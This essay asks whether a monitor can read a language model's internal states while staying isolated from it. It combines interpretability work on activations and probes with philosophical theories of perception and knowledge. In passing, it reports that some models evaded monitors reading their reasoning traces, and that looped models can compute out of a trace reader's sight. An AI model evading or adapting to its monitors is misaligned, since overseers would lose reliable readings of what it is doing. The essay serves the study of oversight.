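# Can a monitor observe a model's internal states without causal interaction with it?

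## The question, the monitor and the states it would observe

In AI safety, a monitor is a person, program or model whose task is to detect what another model is computing or about to do. Some monitors read only the text that the model writes. Others read its internal states, the numbers it computes between taking in a text and producing one. People who build monitors of internal states want them isolated, so that the model cannot tamper with them and they do not disturb what they observe. But these monitors also need some kind of access to the internal states, which seems to conflict with isolation. Whether a monitor can have both depends on what these states are and what counts as "causal interaction" between a monitor and a model.

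### How a language model runs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. What it has learned sits in its weights: billions of numbers, in a large model, which training sets and which then stay fixed while the model is in use. Nearly all leading models share one design, the Transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through its parts in order. The model first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention block collects information from the lists at the current and earlier positions in the text, a feedforward block transforms the result at each position separately, and both blocks add what they have computed to the list. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective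 on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the step is a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list at one position after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

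The numbers in these lists, and the others that the blocks compute along the way, are the model's activations, which make up its internal state. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, each with a list of 4,096 numbers per token. These lists alone contain about 131,000 numbers per token, or 131 million for a text of a thousand tokens. In principle, the weights and the input determine all the activations, and the only random step is the software's draw of the next token.

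Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem before they answer. The trace is output, not a view of the model's internal state. The model samples the trace's tokens in the same way as the answer's, and each token omits most of the internal state, because a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the model computes that choice from a list of thousands of numbers.

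The trace has a special role because the model takes it back in as input. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the same loop as hidden computation turned into public tokens, but cautions that the text may be wrong and that later computation may ignore it.

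This account of a single trip through the layers simplifies how at least one current system works. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped Transformer, which sends activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. A looped model still has internal states and writes text, but it can do more of its work between tokens, where someone reading the trace cannot see it.

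### Readings and probes

A reading is the signal a monitor obtains from an internal state, such as a copied activation or a score computed from it. An activation may be a list of 4,096 numbers, which a person can't interpret just by looking. Many monitors of internal states therefore use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations.

The term comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In networks that classify images, they trained a separate linear classifier at each layer to name the object in the picture from that layer's activations alone. In ResNet-50, the probe's error was 99 per cent on the raw image and fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 per cent after the last block. The raw image already held all the information about the object that any later layer could use, but a simple classifier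 could extract it more easily from deeper layers. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and stressed that the measurements never influenced the network.

Probes have since gone into commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team ran labelled prompts through the model, collected the activations from a layer near the middle, and trained the probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe computes a score for each new prompt, and a score above a fixed threshold can trigger a safeguard. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, monitoring adds only the probe's own computation. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model reading the same prompts,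 with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design.

### Why look inside a model

One argument for observing internal states applies to agents in general, not just language models. Paul Colognese, who writes on AI alignment, considers an agent that senses its surroundings and acts to bring about some target state, and an overseer who wants to prevent bad outcomes. The overseer can see the surroundings and the agent's behaviour and internals, and can shut the agent down or retrain it. The agent's behaviour may reveal the target only when it is too late to intervene. But if the agent reliably picks actions that lead to its target over actions that do not, something inside it must distinguish the two, and whatever does so carries information about the target. Colognese calls this internal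 target information. The agent uses it to choose its actions, so it exists before the outcome does.

His simplest example is a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15. An observer who sees only that the radiator has come on cannot tell whether the target is 18 or 25. But the thermostat stores the figure 20, so an overseer who could open it could read the target before the room reached it.

*Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* models the thermostat as a tiny neural network. Its author warns that the post is of low quality, but the arithmetic is easy to check. If T is the room's temperature and G is the target, one unit computes G − T and a second computes T − G, with negative results set to zero. The radiator comes on if the first unit's value is at least as large as the second's, and otherwise the air conditioning does. When the room is at 15 degrees and the target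 is 20, the first unit's value is 5 and the second's is 0.

So the 20 is stored in the weights, as a constant that the network adds, and the activations of the two units hold only the gap of 5. An overseer who reads the 5 also needs to know the room's temperature to recover the target. If the thermostat had a dial whose setting entered the network as another input, the 20 would be an activation. A language model that gets its task from a prompt is presumably closer to the thermostat with the dial. A stored target also may not be recognisable. In the version without a dial, doubling both the constants and the weights that multiply the room's temperature, then halving the weights that follow the two units, changes the stored 20 to a 40 but leaves the device's behaviour exactly the same. Colognese expects internal target information to be extremely hard to find in an arbitrary neural network.

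Researchers have found some cases in language models that resemble the thermostat. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a technique that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the company's model Claude more likely to say that word later. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the pattern for the rhyme word is already active at the start of the line, and swapping in the pattern for a different word changed the whole line. The technique also detects intermediate steps that Claude doesn't write out. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but the "spider" pattern is active partway through the layers, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer to 6.

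*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a planned word as one whose representation causes the model both to produce the word later and to write a context that leads up to it. Decoding a future word with a probe is therefore not enough to show that the model plans it. The swaps in the rhyme experiment come close to this standard because the researchers changed the internal state and the line changed with it.

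Other studies compare internal states with the reasoning trace directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, and in some cases it succeeded before the model had written any reasoning tokens. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often contained reasons for the reversed decision rather than objections to it, and a person reading only the trace would have taken those reasons at face value.

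How much a monitor gains from internal states varies with the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), on a broad test of general knowledge, probes could decode the final answer well before the trace showed any commitment to it. On harder science questions, the probes and the trace improved together. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), on tasks that require combining several steps, early activations were nearly useless for predicting the answer, which became readable only in the last step or two. This limits what an overseer can expect to learn early, but it does not itself count against Colognese's argument. A model can contain a goal before it has worked out an answer, just as the thermostat has its target of 20 from the start but no record of when the radiator will next switch off.

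Monitoring internal states could also help if other kinds of oversight weaken. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current ways of overseeing AI systems are likely to erode. Readable reasoning traces are among those at risk. In his summary of the report, Taylor describes methods that examine internal representations as a promising backup, but too immature to make up for losses in other kinds of oversight.

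### Why isolate the monitor

A reading is useful only while it tracks what the model is doing, and a model that can affect its monitor might make the readings unreliable. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI found in adversarial tests that models of its Astra class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning traces. A model may evade a monitor by tampering with its software or by adapting to it, meaning that the model's behaviour or activations change because the monitor is there. Training is one possible cause of such adaptation, and Taylor therefore recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training so that these remain independent checks.

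The other reason for isolating the monitor is to avoid disturbing the model. If taking a reading changed the activations, the monitor would be observing a computation it had partly caused, and the change might also impair the model's work.

These worries concern different causal paths, but the phrase "causal interaction" covers them all. We can separate three relations using counterfactual dependence. B depends counterfactually on A if B would have been different had A been different.

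A thermometer on the wall of a room would show a higher temperature if the room were warmer. Warming the bulb with a finger would not change the room's temperature, apart from the trivial amount of heat that a real thermometer exchanges with the air. The influence runs from the thing observed to the instrument. When the thing observed is a model, model-to-monitor influence is the causal path by which the model's state affects the monitor's reading.

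Now suppose the thermometer gives off enough heat to warm the room. The room still affects the thermometer, but part of what the thermometer measures is now its own heat. The thermometer's effect on the room corresponds to monitor-to-model influence. For AI models, this influence includes physical disturbance and any other way the monitor, its readings or its existence affects the model. For example, developers might use a reading in training, the model's input might mention the monitor, or an overseer might stop the model because of a reading.

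Finally, suppose two rooms share a boiler and each has a thermometer. When the boiler burns harder, both readings rise, so a person who sees only the east room's thermometer can estimate the west room's temperature fairly well. But opening a window in the west room lowers the temperature there without changing the reading in the east room. The boiler is a common cause, an earlier event or process that produces two later ones, which then correlate although neither affects the other. Similarly, two copies of a language model with the same weights and input should have matching activations even if no signal passes between them.

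### Two forms of the question

Full isolation means that neither the model nor the monitor affects the other. The question is then whether the monitor can observe the model's internal states. An ordinary thermometer is not isolated in this sense, because the room affects it. A fully isolated monitor could be linked to the model only by a common cause, as a thermometer in one room can indicate the temperature of another if both temperatures have the same cause. It is disputable whether someone who reads that thermometer has observed the other room's temperature or only inferred it.

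Under one-way isolation, the weaker condition, the model affects the monitor but the monitor does not affect the model. The question is then whether a monitor can take readings from a running model and leave it exactly as it would have been, even after people begin to act on the readings. One-way isolation would prevent disturbance, and it would prevent adaptation to the extent that adaptation requires the monitor to affect the model. It would leave open the path from model to monitor, which carries the reading and through which a model could also make the reading misleading.

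## Whether perceiving a thing requires being affected by it

Philosophers of perception have long argued about whether a person can see a thing that has no effect on her. This resembles the question of whether someone can observe the west room's temperature on the east room's thermometer. Many philosophers hold the causal theory of perception, on which she cannot, because seeing an object partly consists in having an experience that the object causes. If the theory is true and also applies to monitors, a fully isolated monitor cannot perceive a model's internal states, however accurate its output.

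### Grice's clock and pillar

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, gave the theory its modern form. He wanted to analyse the ordinary notion of perceiving an object, which people have without knowing any optics. Suppose it looks to a woman as if there is a clock on the shelf. To see a clock there, she must at least have one before her eyes on the shelf, but Grice thought this was not enough. An expert might stimulate her brain so that she seems to see a clock even when the shelf is empty. Suppose he does this while a clock happens to be there, and her impression stays the same when someone moves the clock or takes it away. Grice judged that she does not see the clock, because it plays no part in producing her impression.

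In his other case, nobody interferes with the brain. A man seems to see a pillar at a certain distance, and a pillar like that does stand there. But a mirror he has not noticed stands in front of it and reflects a similar pillar elsewhere. He sees the reflected pillar and not the one behind the mirror. The tempting explanation is that only the reflected pillar affects how things look to him.

Philosophers call an experience like the woman's a veridical hallucination: it is accurate, but she is not perceiving what it is accurate about.

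A thing can also affect someone's experience without her perceiving it. The sun and her own eyes affect nearly everything she sees, but she does not usually see them. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested excluding them on the grounds that a change in the sun would alter all her visual impressions, whereas a change in the thing she sees would alter only some. Grice's counterexample was a dark night on which several torches each light up a different object. Tampering with one torch would change only some of the viewer's impressions, even if the torch itself were out of her sight. He proposed instead that a person perceives an object if it contributes to her impression in the same kind of way as, for example, her hand does when she looks at it in good light. He left it to specialists to find out what way that is.

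P. F. Strawson, another leading defender of the theory, held that causal dependence is part of the concept of perception. Hyman quotes several versions of this claim in *The Evidence of our Senses*. In 1992 Strawson wrote that we do not discover the dependence through science or careful observation, since anyone who thinks of the senses as a source of true judgements about an objective world already has the idea. He had argued for the claim in 1974 on the grounds that we connect perceiving with knowing so closely that we will not count someone as perceiving a thing if she is right about it only by luck. Her experience must therefore be dependable, and Strawson thought that a dependable experience must depend causally on the facts.

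### Lewis's test: what if the scene had been different?

Grice did not specify which kind of causation perception requires. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, tried to specify it without relying on the details of the human eye. Ordinarily, light from a scene reaches the retina, signals travel up the optic nerve, and the person has an experience that more or less matches the scene. For Lewis, an experience matches the scene to the extent that its content is correct, since it cannot match a landscape the way a scale model does. He takes that content to be roughly the content of the belief the experience tends to produce.

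He began with a simple proposal, that someone sees if and only if the scene before her eyes causes a matching visual experience. This is nearly right, but his Light Meter example shows that it is too broad. Electrodes in a blind man's brain give him the experience of a certain sort of landscape when they are turned on. A light meter on his head turns them on whenever the average brightness in front of him exceeds a threshold. By chance he is facing such a landscape, and it is bright enough to turn on the electrodes. The scene causes a matching experience, but the man does not see it.

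Lewis rejected the view that seeing requires the standard process, so he could not put this down to the strange machinery alone. His reason was the Prosthetic Eye, in which a miniature camera sends its signal to a computer, which stimulates the wearer's brain to produce an experience that matches the scene. He wrote that when such devices work perfectly, the blind will see. And if it turned out that a few people's visual systems had always worked on different principles from everybody else's, we wouldn't say that those people don't really see.

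Reliability over time doesn't distinguish perception from lucky hallucination either. A run of lucky hallucinations could last for years and they would still be hallucinations. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work only once, while the wire touched its contact, but the wearer would see during that moment.

What the man with the light meter lacks is a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence. If he had been facing a brightly lit car park, he would have had the same experience of a landscape. The wearer of a working prosthetic eye would have had the experience of a car park. Lewis made the required pattern precise. There must be a large class of alternative scenes that could have been before the person's eyes, and it must divide into many subclasses, which do not overlap and together make up the whole class, such that:

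1. any scene in the large class would cause a visual experience that closely matches it; and
2. any two scenes in different subclasses would cause different visual experiences.

Lewis includes the second condition because he takes seeing to be a capacity to tell alternatives apart, and an experience with very little content can match many scenes without distinguishing them. For example, every pitch-dark scene produces the same matching experience.

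The pattern may have gaps. A person can see even though a laser beam aimed at her eyes would have blinded her at once. A man who must do business with Martians but cannot stand the sight of them might have a hypnotist make him see a black cat whenever a Martian is in front of him, and he still sees normally when no Martians are around. The pattern also comes in degrees, since the class can be larger or smaller, the subclasses more or less numerous, and the match closer or looser. Lewis therefore expected borderline cases, such as partial blindness and crude prosthetic vision.

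### When the match has another source

Two of Lewis's examples are especially relevant to monitors. In the Screen, a man is hallucinating at random, and the state of his brain determines what he will hallucinate a few seconds later. A fast computer reads his brain state, predicts the hallucination and lights up a screen in front of his eyes to match it. His experience matches the scene every time, but he does not see the screen.

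We can say that his experience would have been different if the screen had shown something else, but only by reasoning backwards in time. A different picture would have come from a different earlier brain state, which would also have produced a different hallucination. Lewis called such statements backtracking counterfactuals and did not count them as causal dependence. The proper test is to change the screen while keeping the past fixed. If someone knocked over one of the lights, the picture would change but the experience would not, just as opening a window in the west room would not change the reading on the east room's thermometer. The earlier brain state caused both the picture and the experience. Replay, in which a separate copy of a model recomputes the activations from the same weights and inputs, has a similar structure.

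The Screen also shows that a weaker requirement is not enough for seeing, namely that the laws of nature and the prevailing conditions together guarantee that experience and scene correspond. The man's set-up meets that requirement, but he does not see.

Lewis's case of the Censor is harder. A person's eyes work perfectly, and the scene before her causes a matching experience in the normal way. But a censor would give her exactly the same experience if the scene were any different. The scene is the right one, so the censor does nothing. Lewis concluded that she does not see, because she has no capacity to tell scenes apart and the match is a lucky accident.

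Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replied that this is a clear case of seeing, and reported that most of the people he had asked agreed. (Bruce Le Catt was a pen name of Lewis himself, so the two positions are less independent than they look.) His argument turns on a stage partway between scene and experience, say a signal in the optic nerve. The censor checks the scene early and would intervene late, after the signal has passed this stage. The dependence then runs as follows:

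- If the scene had been different, the experience would have been the same, since the censor would have intervened.
- If the scene had been different, the signal in the nerve would have been different, since the censor would not yet have acted.
- If the signal had been different but everything before it had stayed as it was, the experience would have been different. The censor, having checked the actual scene and found it acceptable, would have stayed idle.

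So the experience depends on the signal, which depends on the scene, but the experience does not depend on the scene. Le Catt called this stepwise counterfactual dependence and proposed that it is enough for seeing. With two censors the chain would need three steps, and so on for any finite number. He limited the proposal to censors that are separate from the mechanism that produces the experience. If the censor is built into that mechanism, he thought, it is unclear both intuitively and on his revised account whether this counts as seeing.

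Le Catt may well be right about the word "see". Suppose that a good thermometer shows 20 degrees in a room at 20, while someone stands ready to hold the needle in place if the temperature changes. The thermometer still seems to be measuring the temperature. But a person who needs to know when the room gets colder would learn no more from it than from a painted dial. Monitors are meant to detect differences between a model's internal states, and a monitor that would give the same reading whatever the model did cannot do that, even if its present reading was produced in the right way. For this purpose, a monitor should fit Lewis's stricter pattern.

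### Is causation part of the concept?

Most critics of the theory accept that the woman does not see the clock but deny that her case reveals a conceptual truth about causation. Alan White and John Hyman are among those who argue that experience might depend on the world in a non-causal way, according to *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* (Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke, 2016). Paul Snowdon proposed a demanding test for a conceptual truth, which is that anyone who has the concept, whatever their education, should be able to acknowledge the truth more or less at once. The causal condition might instead resemble the fact that whales are mammals, which is true and widely accepted, although a person can have the concept of a whale without believing it.

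Hyman also attacks Strawson's arguments directly. In a 1998 version of his argument, Strawson said that an experience counts as a perception only if its relation to the object rules out being right by accident. Hyman imagines a spectator at a race who sees the sprinter Sally Fleetfoot and takes her to be Sally, not knowing that Sally has an identical twin who also runs. The spectator is right partly by luck, but she certainly sees Sally. Hyman says that Strawson's 1974 argument treats a perception as a kind of impression, so that we need something further, such as a cause, to distinguish the impressions that are perceptions from those that aren't. He thinks this is a mistake, because people can perceive things subliminally without seeming to perceive anything. On his view, a perception of a tree is just an instance of the relation between a person and a tree she perceives.

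The twins example refutes the claim that perception excludes luck. But the spectator's eyes are responding to Sally in the usual way, so the example doesn't show that someone can perceive a thing without being affected by it. Hyman's positive view doesn't show this either, since a relation between two things may still require one to affect the other. These criticisms do weaken the inference from people to machines. If causation is part of the concept of perceiving, it should constrain anything that perceives, but if it is only a fact about how human eyes work, we would need a separate reason to think it constrains a monitor.

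Replacing causal dependence with another kind of dependence would probably not help an isolated monitor. Roberts and colleagues note that non-causal views typically still require experience to depend counterfactually on the environment. Lewis holds that non-backtracking counterfactual dependence between distinct events is causal dependence. A monitor whose readings would change if the model's state changed is not fully isolated, even if we don't call the link causal.

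In *Causality and Perception*, a short blog post, McGinn goes further than most critics. He supposes that God has set up a harmony between the world and our experiences, with no causal links between them, and thinks it sounds wrong to say that we would then see nothing. If he is right, perceiving is compatible with full isolation. But his harmony is hard to distinguish from the Screen. In both, something arranges the match in advance, and changing the scene alone would leave the experience as it was. McGinn doesn't explain why the subject sees in the harmony case but not in the Screen case, and he says he does not know what kind of concept seeing is if it isn't a causal one.

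### What non-philosophers say about the cases

Since much of the case for a conceptual truth rests on what people find obvious, Roberts and colleagues asked some people without philosophical training. They recruited 140 participants through the University of Warwick, most of them students. They excluded seven who had studied philosophy and another 65 who got at least one comprehension question wrong, which left 68. Each participant read six cases in random order and rated, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 10 (agree strongly), a statement such as "You see the actual snake". Five of the cases matter here:

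| Case | Situation | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A hidden mirror stands in front of the pillar and reflects an identical one | 2.1 |
| Dog | You face a dog but wear a headset showing live images of an identical dog behind you | 2.4 |
| Clock | A scientist stimulates your brain so that you seem to see a clock, and a matching clock is there | 4.4 |
| Snake | A drug makes you seem to see a snake, and a matching snake is there | 4.7 |
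| Tomato | You look at a tomato and nothing odd is going on | 9.4 |

Participants were more divided on Clock and Snake than the averages show. In both cases the most common answer was 1, given by 25 per cent for Clock and 22 per cent for Snake, but the next most common was 10, given by 15 and 21 per cent. If people generally believed that seeing an object requires the object to cause the experience, they should have rejected all four abnormal cases. They firmly rejected only Pillar and Dog, where a mirror or a headset is in the way. The researchers therefore infer that ordinary intuitions strongly support at most a "no blocker" condition, that nothing physical stands in the line of sight. The Dog and Clock descriptions explicitly told participants that the experience would have stayed the same without the object, but this made no detectable difference.

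This is decent evidence against the causal requirement being a conceptual truth of Snowdon's kind, though the sample was small and unusual. The researchers dropped just over half of their participants, arguing that people who misread a case are not answering about that case. They also considered whether the people who agreed meant "see" loosely, as when a delirious man sees pink rats, and included the word "actual" partly to guard against this.

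Another explanation is harder to exclude. The mirror and the headset plainly stop light from the object from reaching the eyes, but the scientist and the drug do not. A participant could picture herself with her eyes open in front of a real snake and suppose that both the snake and the drug contribute to her experience. She would then be applying a causal condition rather than rejecting it. The paper's reply to a related suggestion is that the words "as it happens" present the match as a coincidence, but calling the match a coincidence does not tell the reader that the eyes have stopped working.

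### Shadows, darkness and missing signals

Other critics point to things that people seem to see but that seem to cause nothing. In *Some Principles of Ephemeral Vision*, Matthen gives the example of a shadow on a wall, which we see in the ordinary sense of the word. But a shadow is just a part of a surface that gets less light, and Matthen argues that it has no physical power to cause an impression. He concludes that Grice's theory does not capture ordinary usage.

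Matthen treats absences differently. After a thief took the *Mona Lisa* from the Louvre, crowds came to look at the empty space where it had hung. He thinks they saw a wall and believed on that evidence that the painting was missing, but did not see its absence. This seems right, and it poses no problem for the causal theory, since the wall reflected light into their eyes.

Darkness is a harder case, because we say that we cannot see in the dark, yet, as Lewis pointed out, we find out by sight that it is dark. He thought that "see" is ambiguous, and that only one of its senses requires an experience with rich content. His analysis can explain the other sense, in which we see that it is dark, because we would have had a different experience if the lights had been on. The same explanation applies to the shadow, since the wall would have looked different if it had been evenly lit.

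Whether such dependence counts as causation is also disputed. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* draws on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two concepts of cause. In the first, a cause makes a difference to its effect, while in the second, it produces the effect through a physical process, such as a transfer of energy. The two usually go together, but something that fails to happen can make a difference without physically producing anything. If a plant dies because a gardener didn't water it, his failure made a difference, since watering would have saved the plant, but no physical process ran from him to the plant.

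The paper applies this to predictive processing, a theory of the brain on which a higher stage of the visual system predicts the signal that a lower stage is about to receive. The lower stage passes up only errors, so it sends nothing if the prediction is right. Similarly, a friend you've told to meet your flight unless you call will come to the airport when you don't call. If perceiving requires production, and the brain does work like this, then much of what we think of as seeing is veridical hallucination, because where the prediction is correct, no energy passes from the object to the higher stages. The paper accepts this conclusion. Someone who thinks that causes need only make a difference can say that the missing error signal connects the higher stages to the world.

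A monitor could have a similar design. Software running alongside the model might compare the model's activations with a prediction and alert the monitor only when they diverge. While there is no alert, nothing travels from the model to the monitor. The monitor then perceives nothing if perception requires production, but if difference-making is enough, the absence of an alert counts as an observation that the activations match the prediction, provided that a divergence would have triggered an alert.

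For monitors, difference-making is the better standard. An overseer wants to know whether the monitor would respond if the internal state changed, and production does not settle that, as the Light Meter example shows, where light from the landscape does reach the instrument. Missing signals are also common inside computers. Lewis's own example was a circuit of exclusive-or gates, which give an output when exactly one of their two inputs carries a signal, so every output depends partly on the absence of the other signal. Strictly requiring production could therefore cast doubt on whether one computer ever reads another. But difference-making also makes isolation harder to achieve. A line that has never carried an alert is still a path of influence from the model to the monitor, because it would have carried one if the model's state had been different.

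### From eyes to instruments

Nearly all of this concerns visual experience, which a monitor may not have. Lewis's prosthetic eye contains a camera and a computer, but a person has the resulting experience, so extending the analysis to an instrument is an assumption. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* points out that Grice's theory determines which pillar the man sees but doesn't explain what a visual impression is. If someone's finances look dangerously compromised to you, the finances may have caused that impression, but it isn't a visual one. Likewise, the causal theory can determine which internal state a probe's score is about, but not whether computing a score is enough like having an experience to count as perceiving.

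There are some grounds for the assumption. Lewis left open whether someone could see by means of a substitute that roughly played the role of visual experience. Matthen allows unconscious impressions, and argues that vision should be defined by its function, not its mechanism, since insects and machines can have it without retinas. On his account, vision lets the perceiver keep track of an object. A monitor that uses its readings to keep track of a model's states would at least be a candidate perceiver.

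Given this assumption, Lewis's two conditions apply to monitors if we replace scenes with internal states and experiences with readings. A monitor that copies thousands of activations can distinguish a great many states, but a probe that answers only yes or no sorts them into two classes. That is hardly the "many" subclasses Lewis asked for, so the probe would be a borderline perceiver. It need not be a bad monitor, since its answer contains so little detail. The danger is that a monitor's output will include detail that doesn't depend on the model's internal states, as with the blind man's landscape. If a monitor turned a single coarse score into a detailed description of the model's plan, most of the detail could be true only by luck.

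Grice also distinguished seeing from observing. Someone who sees a speck on the horizon may be seeing a battleship, but we would not say she has observed a battleship unless she recognised it as one. By that standard, a monitor that copies activations but cannot identify what they represent has not observed that the model is, for example, planning a rhyme.

It is less certain that examining a stored copy of something counts as perceiving it. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued that we literally see our dead ancestors in photographs, because a camera records them mechanically, without a mind in the causal chain. Matthen disagrees, because a photograph of your grandmother doesn't show how she is now, and you cannot walk around it to see her from the other side. If Matthen is right, a monitor that reads saved activations is examining a record of the model's states rather than perceiving the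 states themselves, though a record is enough for many purposes.

None of these accounts requires the perceiver to affect what she perceives. Lewis's conditions concern only how the scene would affect the experience. People see stars by light that set out long before they were born. Even *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing*, which ties seeing to the activity of looking, requires only that the perceiver direct her own gaze. One of Matthen's formulations of seeing a thing includes the ability to act on it, but someone can have that ability and never use it. So perceiving is still possible under one-way isolation.

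If the causal theory is right, a fully isolated monitor could not perceive the model's internal states. Lewis claimed only that his conditions were sufficient for seeing, and he set aside some cases that he found unclear. One was blindsight, in which people take in information about a scene but say they have no visual experience of it. Another was a person whose experience is always wrong, but so systematically that she can work out what is there. In these cases, too, the scene affects the person. A fully isolated monitor would be more like the man in front of the screen. Even if its output always matched the model's internal states, it would not perceive them, although it might know about them by inference.

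## Knowledge of a state that had no effect on the knower

A person can know about a thing without seeing it, and sometimes without the thing having affected her at all. In *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Goldman (1967) accepted Grice's view of seeing and used a vase to show how knowing differs. A hologram of another vase blocks a man's view of the vase in front of him, so he does not see it, just as Grice's man does not see the pillar behind the mirror. If someone with a clear view tells him that the vase is there, he knows it is there, though he still cannot see it.

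The vase does affect this man through his informant. But Goldman also allowed for knowledge of facts that have no effect on the knower.

### When fact and belief share a cause

Goldman was trying to repair the traditional view that knowledge is true belief based on adequate evidence. Edmund Gettier had published counterexamples to it in 1963. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good evidence for it, yet he does not know it. Goldman argued that this is because Brown's being in Barcelona has no causal connection with Smith's belief. He proposed that a person knows an empirical fact if and only if an "appropriate" causal connection links the fact to her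 belief in it.

In the simplest cases, the fact causes the belief. A traveller finds solidified lava and infers that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, he knows that the mountain erupted. But suppose someone cleared all the lava away, and a century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, put lava there to make it look as if the mountain had erupted. The traveller would have the same evidence and his belief would still be true, but he would not know that the mountain had erupted.

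Goldman called this kind of connection Pattern 1. In Pattern 2, the fact and the belief have a common cause. Suppose a man tells his friend on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and on Monday he goes. If anyone ever knows anything about the future, the friend knows on Sunday that the man will go. The trip cannot have caused the friend's belief, because it happened later, but the man's intention caused both. Pattern 2 also covers knowledge of the past. Goldman knew that smoke had come out of his chimney the night before because he remembered the fire in the fireplace, and the fire had caused both the smoke and his belief.

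The common cause must produce the fact. Suppose the man changes his mind after talking to his friend, but on Monday kidnappers force him to go downtown at gunpoint. The friend's belief was true and his evidence was just as good, but the friend did not know the man would go. Goldman also required the knower to reconstruct the important links of the causal chain correctly. If a newspaper misprints a true report so that it states the opposite, and a careless reader overlooks the word "not", a causal chain connects the fact to the reader's true belief, but he does not know the fact.

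On this theory, someone in the east room who knows that one boiler heats both rooms can know the west room's temperature from the east room's thermometer. If a window is open in the west room and an electric heater happens to replace exactly the heat lost, her estimate is still correct, but it is no longer knowledge. The man in front of Lewis's screen could also know what is on it without seeing it, if he understood how the computer worked. In the same way, a monitor that relied on replay could know a running model's activations, provided that the shared weights and inputs had actually produced both the original and the replayed activations.

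A causal connection does not always give knowledge, though. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives the example of someone at home who sees Jimmy come through the door when it could have been his twin brother Johnny. Jimmy's arrival causes the person to believe that Jimmy is home, but they do not know it, because Johnny would have looked the same. Unlike Goldman's friend, who knows without seeing, the spectator who sees Sally Fleetfoot and is unaware of her twin does not, by this standard, know that the runner is Sally.

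### Information without a signal

Dretske explained knowledge in terms of information instead. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if two conditions hold:

1. given r and what the receiver already knows, the probability that s is F is 1; and
2. given only what the receiver already knows, that probability is less than 1.

The reference to prior knowledge matters because the same signal can carry different information for people who know different things. A message that a chess opponent's knight has not moved to one square also carries the information that it has moved to another, but only for a player who knows that the knight could move only to those two squares. Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. He restricted this analysis to perceptual knowledge, but his definition of information also applies to gauges, computers and neurons.

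The probability must come from a lawful dependence, not from a coincidence. Dretske's thermometer carries the information that his room is at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, but it carries none about your room, even if yours is also at 72, because its reading does not depend on your room's temperature. If one boiler reliably kept both rooms at the same temperature, the thermometer could carry information about both. Similarly, Dretske's barometer responds to present atmospheric conditions and so indicates the coming weather, which has not yet affected it.

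Dretske concluded in his 1981 book that if two points have the right statistical relations, there is a channel between them and information passes from one to the other, even with no direct physical link. *A pluralist view about information*, by Fortin, Lombardi and Vanni, quotes this passage and illustrates it with a source that transmits to two receivers, A and B, which are physically isolated from each other. Someone who looks at A can learn the state of B, and if B is further from the source, she can learn it before the signal reaches B.

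Many physicists and engineers would deny that any information passed between A and B, because no signal travelled between them. Fortin and colleagues call this view the physical interpretation of information and Dretske's the epistemic interpretation. They argue that the same mathematics supports both, and that each is useful for a different purpose. López and Lombardi (2019), in *No communication without manipulation*, say that communication requires that intervening on the source can change the destination. On their account, A and B are correlated but do not communicate.

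This is partly a dispute about words, because everyone agrees that A is evidence about B and that changing A would not change B. Information theory can measure these two facts separately.

### One bit of correlation, no causal flow

Suppose the source tosses a fair coin and sends the result to both receivers without error. Each receiver shows heads half the time, and both always show the same result.

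Their mutual information measures how much the state of A reduces someone's uncertainty about the state of B. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Once she has seen A, she has no uncertainty left about B, so the mutual information is

I(A; B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

This is the largest value possible for two receivers with two states each. It is also symmetric, so B provides as much information about A as A does about B.

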